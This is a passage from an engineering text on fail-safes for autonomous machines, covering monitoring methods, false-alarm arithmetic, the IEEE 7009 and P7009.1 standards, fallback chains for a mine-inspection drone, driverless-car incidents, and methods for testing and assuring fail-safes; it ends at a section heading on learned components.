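The simplest method is a fixed *limit*, such as a minimum battery charge or a minimum distance from people. A geofence limits position with a virtual boundary around a geographical zone. In *Controlling interactions with other systems*, Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat propose geofences for factories and production sites where autonomous machines move. Engineers first analyse the hazards, concentrating on the moving machines, and then draw geofences to reduce them. Limits are fast and easy to test, but they work only if the measured value is right. If a drone's stored position is two metres off, it can cross the boundary without an alarm.

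A *model of expected behaviour* can catch some of these errors. The software predicts what the sensors should report and compares the prediction with the actual reading. If the drone flies along a tunnel at 2 m/s for five seconds, it should cover 10 m, but the beacons might place it at 8.5 m. A monitor set to raise an alarm at a difference of 1 m would then do so. The difference doesn't show which figure is wrong, since a beacon may be faulty or the drone may have met a strong draught. A third source, such as the camera, may show which is wrong.

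Engineers train a *learned anomaly detector* on recordings of normal flights, without having to make an explicit prediction. The detector scores new data by how much it differs from the recordings, and the engineers choose the score that triggers an alarm. If they choose a score that 1% of normal flying hours exceed, they accept a false alarm in 1% of normal hours.

The method can detect faults that nobody thought to list, but it measures how unfamiliar something is, not how dangerous. A newly painted tunnel may get a high score, while a slowly corroding connector may get a low one if the recordings came from a drone with the same corrosion. Vehicle cameras have a similar problem. The workshop report gives the example of people carrying umbrellas, a situation that may be underrepresented in training data.

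In *runtime verification*, engineers write a rule in a formal language, and a program checks the running system against it. A rule might require the drone to start its return within one second of losing the beacon signal. The program reads the drone's messages as they arrive and reports a violation as soon as the second has passed if the drone has not started its return.

Some desirable properties don't work as rules of this kind. The workshop report distinguishes safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. A monitor can observe a drone breaking the safety rule "never come within one metre of a person", but not the liveness rule "eventually land", because a drone that is still flying might land later. Engineers have to add a deadline, such as "land within four minutes", before a monitor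 can detect a violation.

Some experimental evidence supports runtime verification. In one of the workshop's case studies, a spacecraft with a camera and a robotic arm must grasp a piece of debris. The engineers formalised some of the 20 requirements, such as those on collision avoidance, contact point and force, and ran monitors in simulation and on a physical testbed. The monitors detected faults the engineers had deliberately introduced. The physical tests also exposed hardware limitations that affected requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation. Another case study monitored the distance between a robot and a human operator in a simulated warehouse, using limits derived from standards for robots that work near people.

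These results show that monitors can check rules written in advance, on faults that engineers anticipated. They provide less evidence about how monitors handle unanticipated faults, or rules that depend on recognising a person correctly. In an example from the workshop report, a vehicle's software detects a person in a picture on the side of a moving bus and infers that a pedestrian is crossing the road. A monitor that relies on the same software would make the same mistake.

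In their roadmap, Farrell and colleagues estimate that techniques for generating monitors automatically from formal specifications are 10 to 20 years away. They put autonomous systems that monitor and verify themselves more than 20 years away.

### Who or what receives the alarm

An alarm can go to another part of the machine, to the person supervising it, or to the organisation that runs it. The right recipient depends mainly on how much time there is to respond. If a drone is about to hit a wall, the alarm has to go straight to the flight controls. If its motors are wearing faster than usual, an entry in the maintenance log may be enough.

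Alarms that go to the machine are vulnerable to common-cause failure, because a monitor that shares a processor with the flight software stops when the processor does. One of the workshop's case studies, a robot that inspects nuclear facilities, runs a safety system in parallel with its control system. Farrell and colleagues write that the two must be physically separate and independent, with enough redundancy to be reliable. The same idea appears in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that covers using non-AI safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment. A simple distance sensor wired to the brakes would be one example.

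An alarm sent to a person has to arrive early enough for them to understand it and act. The workshop's sub-group rated the case studies partly on how quickly a human would have to take over on request. Some systems scored 5 out of 5 and others 1 or 2, so an operator can be a reasonable safeguard for some robots and useless for others.

### How fast detection has to be

Consider a ground robot that is moving at 2 m/s towards an obstacle 3 m away and can brake at 2 m/s². Its stopping distance *d* depends on its speed *v*, the time *t* it needs to detect the obstacle and decide to brake, and its deceleration *a*:

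*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

If detection and decision take 0.8 s, the robot covers 1.6 m before it brakes and 1 m while braking, so it stops 0.4 m short of the obstacle. If they take 1.1 s, it covers 2.2 m before it brakes and would need 3.2 m in total, so it hits the obstacle at about 0.9 m/s. Detection and decision can take at most 1 s if the robot is to avoid a collision.

An attempt to reduce false alarms could easily add the 0.3 s that causes the collision. Suppose the robot's camera takes ten images per second, and the monitor waits for three images in a row that show an obstacle. This takes 0.3 s. If the other steps take 0.5 s, the total is 0.8 s. To make the robot brake less often for specks of dust, an engineer might require six images instead. This would raise the total to 1.1 s, and the robot would no longer stop in time for a real obstacle.

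Slowing down gives the robot more time to detect an obstacle and decide how to respond. At 1.5 m/s, it needs only about 0.6 m to brake, so it has 1.6 s to do both if the obstacle is 3 m away. At 1 m/s, it has 2.75 s. A robot that slows down whenever its sensors are unreliable therefore gives its monitor more time to check.

No remote operator could respond reliably within 1 s. If an operator needs five seconds to look at the screen, understand the alarm and press a button, the robot travels 10 m in that time. Other hazards develop more slowly. Suppose the error in the mine drone's stored position grows by 5 cm per second, the drone is flying 1 m from a wall, and the monitor raises an alarm once the error reaches 0.5 m. The alarm comes after ten seconds, and the drone would take at least another ten to reach the wall. An operator who is watching could intervene in that time.

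### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor that seems accurate can still raise mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. For example, if it catches 99% of anomalies and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours, but only one anomaly occurs in 10,000 flying hours, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every correct one.

This happens because anomalies are rare compared with normal hours (a low *base rate*). The table shows how much different improvements would help over 10,000 flying hours with one anomaly.

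| Monitor | Real alarms (average) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, false alarm in 1% of hours | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| Catches every anomaly, false alarm in 1% of hours | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Catches 99%, false alarm in 0.1% of hours | 0.99 | 10 | 9% |
| Two independent monitors like the original, both of which must agree | 0.98 | 1 | 50% |

Catching the last 1% of anomalies barely changes the share of alarms that are real. Reducing false alarms raises that share substantially, but even a tenfold reduction leaves about ten false alarms for every real one.

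These figures matter because stopping also carries a risk. In an invented example, an ignored anomaly has a 1 in 20 chance of injuring someone, and an unplanned landing has a 1 in 1,000 chance because a truck may be coming down the tunnel. Without a monitor, the mine should expect 0.05 injuries per 10,000 flying hours. With a monitor that lands the drone at every alarm, there are about 101 landings over the same period, and expected injuries double to 0.1 even though the monitor catches nearly every anomaly.

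A graded intervention does better. At the first alarm, the drone slows down and compares its beacon position with its camera, and it lands only if this check also finds a problem. If the check is as accurate as the monitor and its errors are independent of the monitor's, landings fall from 101 to about two. Expected injuries fall to about 0.003, assuming that slowing down harms nobody. The drone misses about 2% of anomalies instead of 1%, but it avoids nearly all the unnecessary landings.

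The improvement depends on the two checks being independent. If dust in the tunnel disturbs both the beacon receiver and the camera, the second check will confirm many of the first check's false alarms and may miss the same real anomalies. Engineers usually can't assume independence, so they have to test for it or use sensors that work on different physical principles.

Graded interventions also help operators. An operator who has investigated 100 false alarms will probably respond more slowly to the next one, and may look for a way to turn the monitor off. Operators have less to do when they are told that the drone has slowed down and is checking its position than when it makes an emergency landing, so they can focus on the alarms that the check doesn't rule out.

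The argument doesn't rule out automatic stops, which are most attractive when the hazard develops fast and stopping is nearly harmless. If an unplanned landing had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting someone, landing at every alarm would reduce the expected injuries to about 0.01, a fifth of the figure without a monitor. Immediate braking also makes sense for the ground robot 3 m from an obstacle, because it has no time to confirm the alarm and is safe once it has stopped. Stopping a drone in a busy tunnel or a car on a motorway, however, is often risky.

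### P7009.1 and the move from design to operation

The designer of a drone has to estimate the rates of anomalies and false alarms before the drone enters service, after which the mine operator can count them. The follow-on project, P7009.1, concerns systems already in service. Its published scope covers capabilities that provide a basis for interventions when an anomaly appears, whether the system is operating autonomously or semi-autonomously.

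The scope places the capabilities inside an operational safety management system. McDermid's *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations* defines such a system as the processes, procedures, management activities and cultural aspects that an organisation uses to ensure that it operates safely. At a mine, it would include the rules for reporting a near miss, the meeting that reviews the reports, and the manager with the authority to ground the drones. The system also lets the organisation look for causes and act on them before an accident.

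Suppose three drones drift slightly left at the same junction in one month. None drifts far enough to trigger an alarm, so their fail-safes do nothing, as designed. A safety manager comparing the flight logs notices the pattern, suspends flights through the junction and sends someone to inspect it, who finds that a truck has knocked a beacon out of line. The organisation could find this fault only if someone had the job of comparing logs, because no drone could have detected it from a single flight.

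"Anomalous behaviour" is a useful trigger for P7009.1 because the manager can intervene before anyone has found the cause. But the trigger is vague, since almost any flight will be unusual in some respect. The operator has to decide which anomalies justify an intervention, and the same base-rate arithmetic applies to that decision.

The move to operation also shifts work from the maker to the operator. The maker can build a fail-safe into the drone, but only the mine can run its own safety management system. P7009.1 should therefore suit airlines, railways and mines, which already have such systems, better than a small firm that buys one drone and has no safety staff. The published scope does not specify whether a person, an automatic mechanism or both should intervene.

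The working group's search terms show the same change of emphasis. The query for IEEE 7009 includes stems for "anomaly", "detect", "deviate" and "monitor". The query for the extension includes none of these, but it does include "safety management system", "alert" and "learn from incident". This suggests that the group saw detection methods as belonging mainly in the first standard, and the organisation's response in the second. This is only a hint, because Wallace describes the extension's query as still in development, and the sources listed for the extension in the *7009X Evidence Base* include a survey of methods for detecting anomalies in flight.

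Work on the extension had begun by August 2024, about three months before IEEE authorised P7009.1. On 19 November, a week after the authorisation, the chair gave a public lecture on the standard. According to the summary in *Ain't Misbehavin'* (Wallace, 2024), the lecture focused on how IEEE 7009 and "in-work extensions" to it can address the safety challenges from a "Cambrian explosion" of AI-powered autonomous systems. The scopes of IEEE 7009 and P7009.1 do not mention AI, but the lecture is evidence that the chair saw AI-powered systems as part of their subject. The plural "extensions" may mean that the group was planning more than one, but only P7009.1 is known to have been authorised.

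According to IEEE SSIT's announcement, *Ain't Misbehavin'* (2024), Wallace had been a member of the group since it began and was its vice-chair before he became chair in 2020. At the time of the lecture, he was head of software engineering for the naval ships division of BAE Systems, a defence company. Large defence firms rely on formal safety management, which may have influenced his interest in the subject, though the announcement doesn't make this connection.

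The current status of P7009.1 is uncertain. IEEE's page for the project showed it as active on 2 January 2026. On 5 June, IEEE's page for IEEE 7009 listed no active projects for the same working group, although P7009.1 should appear there. On 25 June, the workshop report by Farrell and colleagues still described the project as forthcoming.

P7009.1's authorisation is unlikely to have expired. P7009's original authorisation lasted four and a half years, and a similar period would keep P7009.1 authorised into 2029. More likely, the project was withdrawn, as P7006 was in 2021, or IEEE's list is wrong. An error seems slightly more likely than a withdrawal, because Marie Farrell, Matt Luckcuck and Michael Fisher worked on both the workshop report and the P7009 group's conference paper, so they had reason to know about a withdrawal. But they mention P7009.1 only in passing and may have written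 the sentence months earlier. The standards board's minutes for the first half of 2026 would record a withdrawal. In either case, IEEE had not published P7009.1 by June 2026, so a mine operator who wanted to follow it had only a statement of its scope.

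## Shutdown, degraded operation and carrying on

An alarm protects people only if the machine then reaches a state of acceptable risk. This is usually easy for a lathe, because the motor supplies the dangerous energy and a button can cut its power. Once the spindle has stopped, the lathe can safely stand idle for a long time.

Cutting the power can be dangerous even on a lathe. A heavy workpiece keeps turning for a while, and a magnetic chuck, which grips the workpiece with an electromagnet, may release it while it is still spinning. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore distinguishes an immediate power cut (stop category 0) from a controlled stop (category 1), in which the motor brakes the machine before its power is cut.

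Cutting the power makes a hovering drone fall, and from a height of 3 m it hits the ground at nearly 8 m/s. Stopping other machines is harmless in itself, but it ends the protection they provide. In one case study in the workshop report by Farrell and colleagues, a drone searches a building's wall for a fire and sprays the flames. If the drone lands safely after a sensor fault, the fire keeps burning.

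### Fallback chains

Engineers usually order the possible responses so that when one becomes impossible, the machine moves to the next. A common order is full function, reduced function, controlled stop and power cut. The table applies this order to the hypothetical mine drone from earlier sections, whose radio receiver has just failed.

| Response | What the drone does | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
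| Full function | Finishes the inspection by camera | A camera as accurate as the beacons, and a further backup |
| Reduced function | Flies home slowly by camera | Camera, stored route, enough battery |
| Controlled stop | Lands where it is | Balance and a reading of the distance to the floor |
| Power cut | Stops its rotors | A switch |

The order is useful because each response needs less equipment than the one above it. The drone doesn't have to try every step. If a rotor breaks, it may have to land immediately, even with a good camera.

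In the workshop report, Farrell and colleagues define robustness as the ability to keep functioning, possibly with a lower level of service, after a fault or an incorrect input. This definition covers the top half of the chain but doesn't limit how long the machine may continue. In aviation, by contrast, an airliner with two engines can fly on one, but its crew then heads for a suitable airport, and authorities limit how far its route may be from such an airport, measured in flying time.

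Moving back up the chain can also cause trouble. If the beacon signal cuts in and out, a drone that resumes its inspection at every recovery may turn round repeatedly until its battery is empty. A common remedy is to make the change one-way, so that once the drone has started for home, it keeps going until a person resets it.

The power cut at the bottom of the chain can also fail. During a demonstration flight at Goodwood in southern England in July 2019, the pilot of a 95 kg drone lost control of it and used the kill switch, which had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where flights wait to land at Gatwick Airport, and came down when its battery ran out. According to the *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II Safety Recommendation Document* from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, it crashed about 40 m from occupied houses and 700 m outside its operating area, without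 injuring anyone.

A working kill switch would have made the drone fall, but probably much nearer to where the pilot lost control. The investigators found that the manufacturer had followed no recognisable standards, so the accident is poor evidence about well-engineered drones. The general lesson is that a kill switch has to work when the rest of the control system does not, which usually requires a separate receiver and connection to the motors.

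### Shutdown and degradation in IEEE 7009

The abstract and scope that IEEE publishes for IEEE 7009 mention neither shutdown nor degraded operation, and do not rank one response above another. Wallace's *A Brief Introduction To The Evidence Base* lists the working group's literature search terms, which include stems of "recover", "inhibit", "moderate" and "preserve" but not "degrade". Those words fit a range of responses, from blocking a single action to returning to normal. But "moderat" would also match a study of moderating factors, so the terms are weak evidence about the standard's requirements.

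MyBotShop's *Pertinent Standard*, a page in a robot supplier's documentation on applying P7009 to simulated shop robots, lists three responses to a failure: stopping, rerouting and moving to a designated safe zone, all without human intervention. A robot that reroutes is still working, so on this reading the standard allows responses other than shutdown. But the page cites no clauses and refers to the standard by its project number, so it may reflect the company's interpretation or an early description of P7009.

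### The mine drone's return flight

*ASUMI* (Hodge, Lewinska and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a mine-drone project, describes a fallback chain in detail. It divides the flight into four stages: the drone surveys the mine under a pilot's control, loses its signal, returns by itself and lands.

Ryan, Badyal and colleagues (2024), including Hodge and Lewinska, describe a design for the same function in *Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments*. In their scenario, a pilot flies the drone into newly blasted side tunnels that are unsafe for people, and the radio link drops.

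The team ruled out landing on the spot. The rough floor could damage the drone, and nobody could safely fetch it. Its lithium battery could also overheat and ignite methane or coal dust, so a crash would be dangerous even in an empty part of the mine.

Their first version of the return reverses the outward flight. The software records every command from the pilot, such as pitch, yaw and speed, and plays them back inverted. The drone therefore flies in and out of each side tunnel again, which wastes time, but it follows a route that was clear a few minutes earlier.

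This can go wrong in two main ways. Rock may have fallen across the route since the drone passed, and the drone may drift because of draughts, dust in the rotors or errors in its motion sensors. In an invented example, a drone that starts in the middle of a tunnel 10 m wide and drifts sideways by 2% over 200 m would end up 4 m off course and 1 m from the wall. Pictures from the outward flight are little help in correcting the drift, because the camera faces only forward and sees the tunnel from the other direction on the way back.

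Ryan and colleagues therefore added requirements that form a fallback chain:

1. The drone uses reflective survey markers on the roof, along with features of the tunnel, to work out where it is.
2. If something blocks the route, it detects the obstacle and changes course.
3. If it cannot calculate any route home, it tries to reach the nearest marker and hovers there, in case the radio link recovers.
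4. If the link stays down and the drone reaches its maximum operating time, it lands.

The team had rejected landing where the link failed, but the chain still ends in a landing because the markers hang in the main corridor and not in the newly blasted tunnels.

Part of the protection is a rule for staff, who must not add or deliberately move objects in the inspection area during a flight, because the return relies on the route staying clear. The Flight Safety Foundation's *BAR Standard RPAS* (2024), a safety standard for drone operators, also combines return-to-home with other measures against the threat of a lost link, listing it alongside radio spectrum analysis and a maximum operating distance, both of which should make losing the link less likely.

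Reserving time for the return also shortens the useful flight. Flights in the scenario last at most about 15 minutes, so if the reversed route takes as long as the outward one, the drone has to start back after 7.5 minutes at the latest. Keeping three minutes in reserve for hovering at a marker would reduce that to six minutes.

### Comparing the responses

A calculation with invented numbers shows how an engineer might choose between three responses to a lost link. Suppose that each has the following chance of harming someone:

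| Response | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Cutting the motors | 0.02 |
| Landing on the spot | 0.004 |
| Flying back, remaining sensors hold | 0.001 |
| Flying back, remaining sensors fail | 0.05 |

If *p* is the chance that the remaining sensors fail on the way, the overall risk *R* of flying back is:

*R* = 0.001(1 − *p*) + 0.05*p* = 0.001 + 0.049*p*

With a 5% chance of sensor failure, flying back has a risk *R* of 0.00345, the lowest of the three options. Landing becomes safer once *p* exceeds about 6%. At 10%, flying back has a risk of 0.0059, about one and a half times that of landing.

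The choice therefore depends on whether the sensors fail in 5% or 7% of returns, and engineers will rarely know the rate that precisely. Dust may also have caused the lost link and now threaten the sensors, which would make *p* higher than on an ordinary flight.

A check could make the exact figure matter less. Suppose the drone hovers briefly and can tell reliably whether its sensors will last. It flies back if they will and lands if they won't, so the risk is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.004 = 0.00115, a third of the risk of always flying back. The check won't be perfect, and hovering uses battery, but even a considerably worse check would be worthwhile.

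Better hardware might work just as well. If a soft cage around the drone reduced the risk from cutting the motors from 0.02 to 0.003, cutting them would be safer than flying back without a check, and it wouldn't depend on any sensors.

In the mine that Ryan and colleagues considered, a landing could cause an explosion. If that raised the risk of landing on the spot from 0.004 to 0.03, and the risk of cutting the motors by at least as much, flying back would remain the best choice until *p* reached about 59%.

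Comparing average risks is also debatable. Flying back has the lower average risk when *p* is small, but a few of those flights have a risk of 0.05, whereas a landing never exceeds 0.004. An authority that capped the risk at 0.01 in any foreseeable condition would insist on landing even if sensors failed in only 1% of returns. Ryan and colleagues follow the British approach, under which a risk must be tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The best of the three options might still fail that test if the maker had left out a cheap sensor check.

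The same arithmetic applies to carrying on with the inspection. If *p* starts at 5% and rises by half a percentage point with each extra minute in the tunnel, one more minute adds about 0.00025 to the risk of the flight home. Five more bring the total to about 0.0047, which is worse than landing immediately. If the drone needs only one more minute to finish, and abandoning the job would mean a repeat flight with a risk above 0.00025, then finishing is safer overall.

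### Regulated and lightly regulated sectors

Who sets these limits depends on the sector. In the abstract of their conference paper on P7009, Farrell and colleagues do not name the sectors of their heavily regulated and lightly regulated use cases.

Two other case studies from the 2026 workshop report can stand in for them. One is a robot that inspects a nuclear facility, and the other is Care-O-bot, a household assistant that researchers have tested in a house at the University of Hertfordshire. The nuclear robot's developers have to convince a regulator that their safety system will work, including its responses when the robot fails. A household robot's maker has more freedom to choose the responses and the level of risk that triggers them.

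That freedom makes the maker's task harder in some ways. Care-O-bot's users can build new behaviours from existing ones, so its designers cannot list every situation in which it might have to stop. A robot that stops in a dark hallway is a trip hazard. If it has to stop while carrying a hot drink within reach of a child, the safest response might be to put the cup down first.

The two sectors probably also err in different directions. A regulator gets the blame for accidents and may favour stopping early, while a company that sells household robots loses customers if the robots keep stopping. In the workshop report, Farrell and colleagues warn that clumsy constraints can produce a system that is safe only because it is "no longer meaningfully autonomous". A standard for both sectors could at least require each developer to record why the system stops, slows down or continues after a given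 failure. The regulator could still set stricter limits.

### Handing over to a person

Many systems have a person as one of their fallbacks. In cars with conditional autonomy, the software drives and the person has to take over on request. The drone in the mine works the other way round, with a pilot flying it and autonomy taking over when the pilot's link fails.

United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping in cars, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over before the car starts to stop itself. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 170 m in ten seconds, so the software has to keep driving competently after it makes the request. This works for problems that can be predicted, such as the end of a motorway, but hardly for a sudden loss of steering.

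Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) takes a harder line in one of its publications. It argues that most people no longer understand the complex systems that keep them safe, so they "cannot sensibly be relied upon to take over if the systems fail suddenly", and it concludes that systems need several levels of resilience of their own. This is an expert judgement rather than a measurement, and it applies less to a trained operator who has been watching a slow problem develop. But even a good operator may be asleep or out of radio contact, so a fallback sequence that includes a handover to a person needs a further step for when nobody answers.

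### Driverless cars that stop in traffic

For a driverless car, that further step is usually to stop. The car industry calls the resulting state a *minimal risk condition*. The risk is minimal only compared with the car's other options at that moment, so it can still be unacceptable.

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening. The company later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. It said the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the replies were late and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

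For a single car, waiting is usually the cautious choice. In the workshop report, Farrell and colleagues point out that mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign may be far less serious than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign. But when many cars wait at once, they can hold up ambulances and fire engines. The blackout was an unusual common-cause failure because it broke nothing in the cars but made them all need help from the same few people.

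Such a fallback can quickly be overwhelmed. In an invented example, ten remote operators who need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 requests a minute. If 60 arrive every minute for ten minutes, 400 are still waiting at the end, and the next car to ask will wait 20 minutes. On an ordinary day with five requests a minute, the same operators would seem more than sufficient.

Moving to a better stopping place can also cause harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from the company Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally better than blocking a lane, but the software had not detected that a person was under the car.

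A rule such as "always stop at once" would have helped in the Cruise accident but made things worse in the blackout. After the blackout, Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue for remote staff, but it also removes a human check at some junctions where the software is unsure.

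## Testing whether a fail-safe works

The mine drone's return routine may go unused for 200 flights and then has to work the first time it is needed. Ordinary flights provide little evidence that it will. Engineers can instead deliberately cause the failure it responds to, check the mechanism at intervals, prove properties of its design mathematically, and combine the results into an argument that outsiders can examine.

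IEEE's public descriptions of IEEE 7009 don't show which of these methods the standard requires. The abstract and scope refer to "specific methodologies and tools" without naming any. The working group's reading list covers all four methods, with a survey of software fault injection, a paper on proof testing, several surveys of formal verification and three parts of the international standard on assurance cases. But Wallace warns that a listed source need not have influenced the text. The standard may still include the weak-to-strong scale from the 2017 proposal, but IEEE's public descriptions don't mention one.

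### Causing the failure on purpose

In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately introduce a fault and watch what the system does. They might unplug the drone's radio receiver in flight to test how the drone responds, or feed the receiver positions that drift by 5 cm per second to test whether the drone detects the fault.

Injecting faults lets a team test a fail-safe against failures that would otherwise be rare. If the beacons fail once in 200 flights, a team would need about 60,000 ordinary flights to see 300 failures, but it can inject 300 in 300 flights. Testing without injection gets very expensive. According to *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems*, validation has to capture both real scenarios and real failure modes, which by one calculation takes billions of miles of field testing.

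The main weakness of fault injection is that engineers inject only the faults they have thought of, often in a simplified form. For example, unplugging a receiver cuts its signal at once, while a corroded connector would make the signal cut in and out. Software can help find difficult cases. The developers of the fire-fighting drone in the workshop report by Farrell and colleagues generate tests by searching a digital model, then check whether the drone behaves as the model predicts. However, the search can only find situations that the model can represent.

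### How many trials are enough

Suppose a mechanism fails with probability *p* each time something calls on it. The chance that it succeeds *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *n* is large enough to push this chance down to 5%, a mechanism that bad would rarely produce a perfect record. Engineers who see one can then claim, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below *p*. The number of trials they need is:

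*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

Showing with 95% confidence that a fail-safe fails no more than 1 time in 100 takes 299 independent trials without a failure. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, it takes 2,995. The number of trials needed is approximately three divided by the failure limit.

The table uses the limits that IEC 61508 sets for its four *safety integrity levels*, which grade protective functions that are rarely needed. The trial counts are calculated from the formula. IEC 61508 also sets requirements for design and development at each level, so passing the trials would not be enough to claim that level.

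| Safety integrity level | Failure rate must be below | Trials needed with no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If each trial of the drone's return takes half an hour, including a battery change, 299 trials take about four working weeks and 2,995 take most of a year. Physical trials of this kind cannot practically demonstrate Level 4.

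A good mechanism can also fail the test. A mechanism that fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, ten times better than a limit of 1 in 100, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 trials. After one failure, the team needs 473 trials in total, with no second failure, to make the same claim. If the team repairs the fault instead, it has a new mechanism and, strictly speaking, should start counting again.

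All these figures hold only if the trials resemble real demands. In an invented example, the drone's return fails in 0.1% of cases in clean air and 20% in thick dust, and a tenth of real signal losses happen in dust. Its true failure rate is then about 2%, twice the limit. A team that tests only in clean air has about a three in four chance of seeing 299 successes in 299 trials. If the team draws its trials in the same proportions as real demands, about 30 of them will be in dust, and the chance of 299 successes falls to 0.2%.

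The trials also have to be independent. Running deterministic software 299 times on the same recorded flight only repeats one result. The calculation is invalid for a system that detects a test and behaves differently during it.

### Checking a mechanism that nobody uses

A mechanism that worked on delivery can break later without anyone noticing. For example, the relay in a drone's kill switch may weld shut and cause no trouble until someone presses the button months later. A *proof test* is a periodic check for such hidden failures.

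If a kill switch develops hidden failures at a rate of λ per year, and engineers find and repair all of them in tests every *T* years, the switch is broken for roughly λ*T*/2 of the time. With one hidden failure every ten years (λ = 0.1), yearly tests leave a 5% chance that the switch will not work when needed. Monthly tests reduce the chance to about 0.4%.

This holds only if the test finds every hidden failure. A workbench check may exercise the relay without showing whether the radio command reaches the end of a tunnel. If the monthly test misses a tenth of hidden failures and the drone stays in service for ten years, those missed failures alone leave an average chance of about 5% that the fail-safe won't work when needed. Twelve incomplete tests a year are no better than one thorough test a year. The mine would gain more from an occasional test in a tunnel than from checking the relay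 every week.

### Proving properties of the design

*Formal verification* uses mathematics to show that a design satisfies a stated rule. In *model checking*, a program checks every state a model of the system can reach and reports any sequence of events that breaks the rule. If the model of the drone's return logic has six modes and ten yes-or-no conditions, it has at most 6,144 states, which a computer can search almost instantly.

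Such a search would find the fault described in the previous section, in which a flickering beacon signal keeps the drone turning round. Physical trials would miss it if the team switched the signal off only once in each trial, however many trials they ran.

The proof covers the model, which rests on assumptions about the drone. Farrell and colleagues recommend writing down what each part assumes and guarantees, then verifying each part with whatever technique suits it. For instance, the route planner might guarantee a distance of 1 m from the walls, assuming that the position error stays below 0.5 m. The planner's proof then depends on evidence that the navigation software keeps the error that small, which would probably come from testing it in tunnels.

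Engineers can also check the same part with several methods. In one of the workshop's case studies, a robot hands table legs to a person helping it assemble a table. Researchers applied formal verification, simulation and physical experiments to the handover, and used the results of each to correct the models or requirements of the others. Farrell and colleagues regard it as an open question how to combine such different results into a single level of confidence, or even how to be sure that the methods test the same property.

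Standards have been slow to take up formal methods. *Collected stopgap measures*, a message on a safety engineers' mailing list, gives one participant's account of a German committee working on IEC 61508. In 2010, most members opposed introducing any assurance based on formal methods. The committee's proposal for work on the subject did not reach the IEC until March 2018. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that software tools could check. A team that wanted to prove its drone met IEEE 7009 would therefore probably have to translate the requirements itself, and an assessor would have to check the translation.

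### Two protections and a shared cause

If a fail-safe detects 99% of hazardous events and responds correctly to 98% of those it detects, it handles about 97% of all hazardous events (0.99 × 0.98) and fails to handle the other 3%.

Engineers often add a second protection. If it has the same performance and fails independently of the first, both fail in 0.0298 × 0.0298 of events, or about 0.09%. The trouble is the word "independently". Suppose that a tenth of each protection's failures come from causes that disable both, such as a shared battery. The uncaught share is then:

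0.1 × 0.0298 + (0.9 × 0.0298)² ≈ 0.0037

That is 0.37%, four times the figure for independent protections, and four-fifths of it comes from the shared causes.

| Arrangement | Hazardous events uncaught |
|---|---|
| One protection | 3% |
| Two, fully independent | 0.09% |
| Two, a tenth of failures shared | 0.37% |
| Three, a tenth of failures shared by all | 0.30% |
| Two, a fiftieth of failures shared | 0.14% |

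Adding a third protection barely helps, because whatever disables the first two disables it as well. Giving the second protection its own battery and a different kind of sensor helps much more.

Testing each protection alone cannot reveal the shared causes. A team could run several hundred perfect trials on each, multiply the results and claim 0.09% without ever having tested both at once. To support that claim by trials alone, it would need more than 3,000 joint trials without an uncaught event, under conditions as bad as the real ones. Most teams will instead have to look through the design for anything the protections share, and judge how much they have missed.

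### Assurance cases

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links evidence to a claim, such as that a drone is acceptably safe to fly in a particular mine. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* describes the essential concept as stating claims and supporting them with argument and evidence. For the mine drone, the top claim might be that losing the radio link does not create an unacceptable risk. The claims below it could be:

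- The drone detects a lost link within one second. Fault injection supports this.
- The return logic always ends in a landing. Model checking supports this.
- The return fails in fewer than 1 in 100 demands. A run of 299 successful trials supports this.
- The test tunnels resemble the mine. Dust measurements and the opinion of a mining engineer support this.

The first three claims each rest on a recognised method, but the claim about the tunnels rests largely on judgement. Without that claim, the 299 trials provide little evidence about the mine, yet a table of test results could easily omit it. Writing out the whole argument lets a reviewer see the gap.

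Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, using a standard set of symbols called Goal Structuring Notation. The developers of an underwater pipe-inspection vehicle, another of the workshop's case studies, combined this notation with *bowtie diagrams*, which show the causes of a hazardous event on one side, its consequences on the other, and the protective barriers in between.

ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) define the structure and terminology of an assurance case but place no requirements on the quality of its contents, so a case can conform to the standard and still be wrong. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, after its safety case failed to identify the fire hazard that destroyed it. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave, which is on the P7009 group's reading list, found that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined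 work on the safety case. People who write a case to confirm what they already believe tend to stop looking for counterevidence. An independent reviewer with the authority to reject the case is a partial remedy.

The international standard for assurance cases also excludes ongoing services. It can support a claim about the drone as a product, but a mine that runs an inspection service needs other ways to show that the service stays safe as the tunnels and staff change.

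### Why learned components are harder to test

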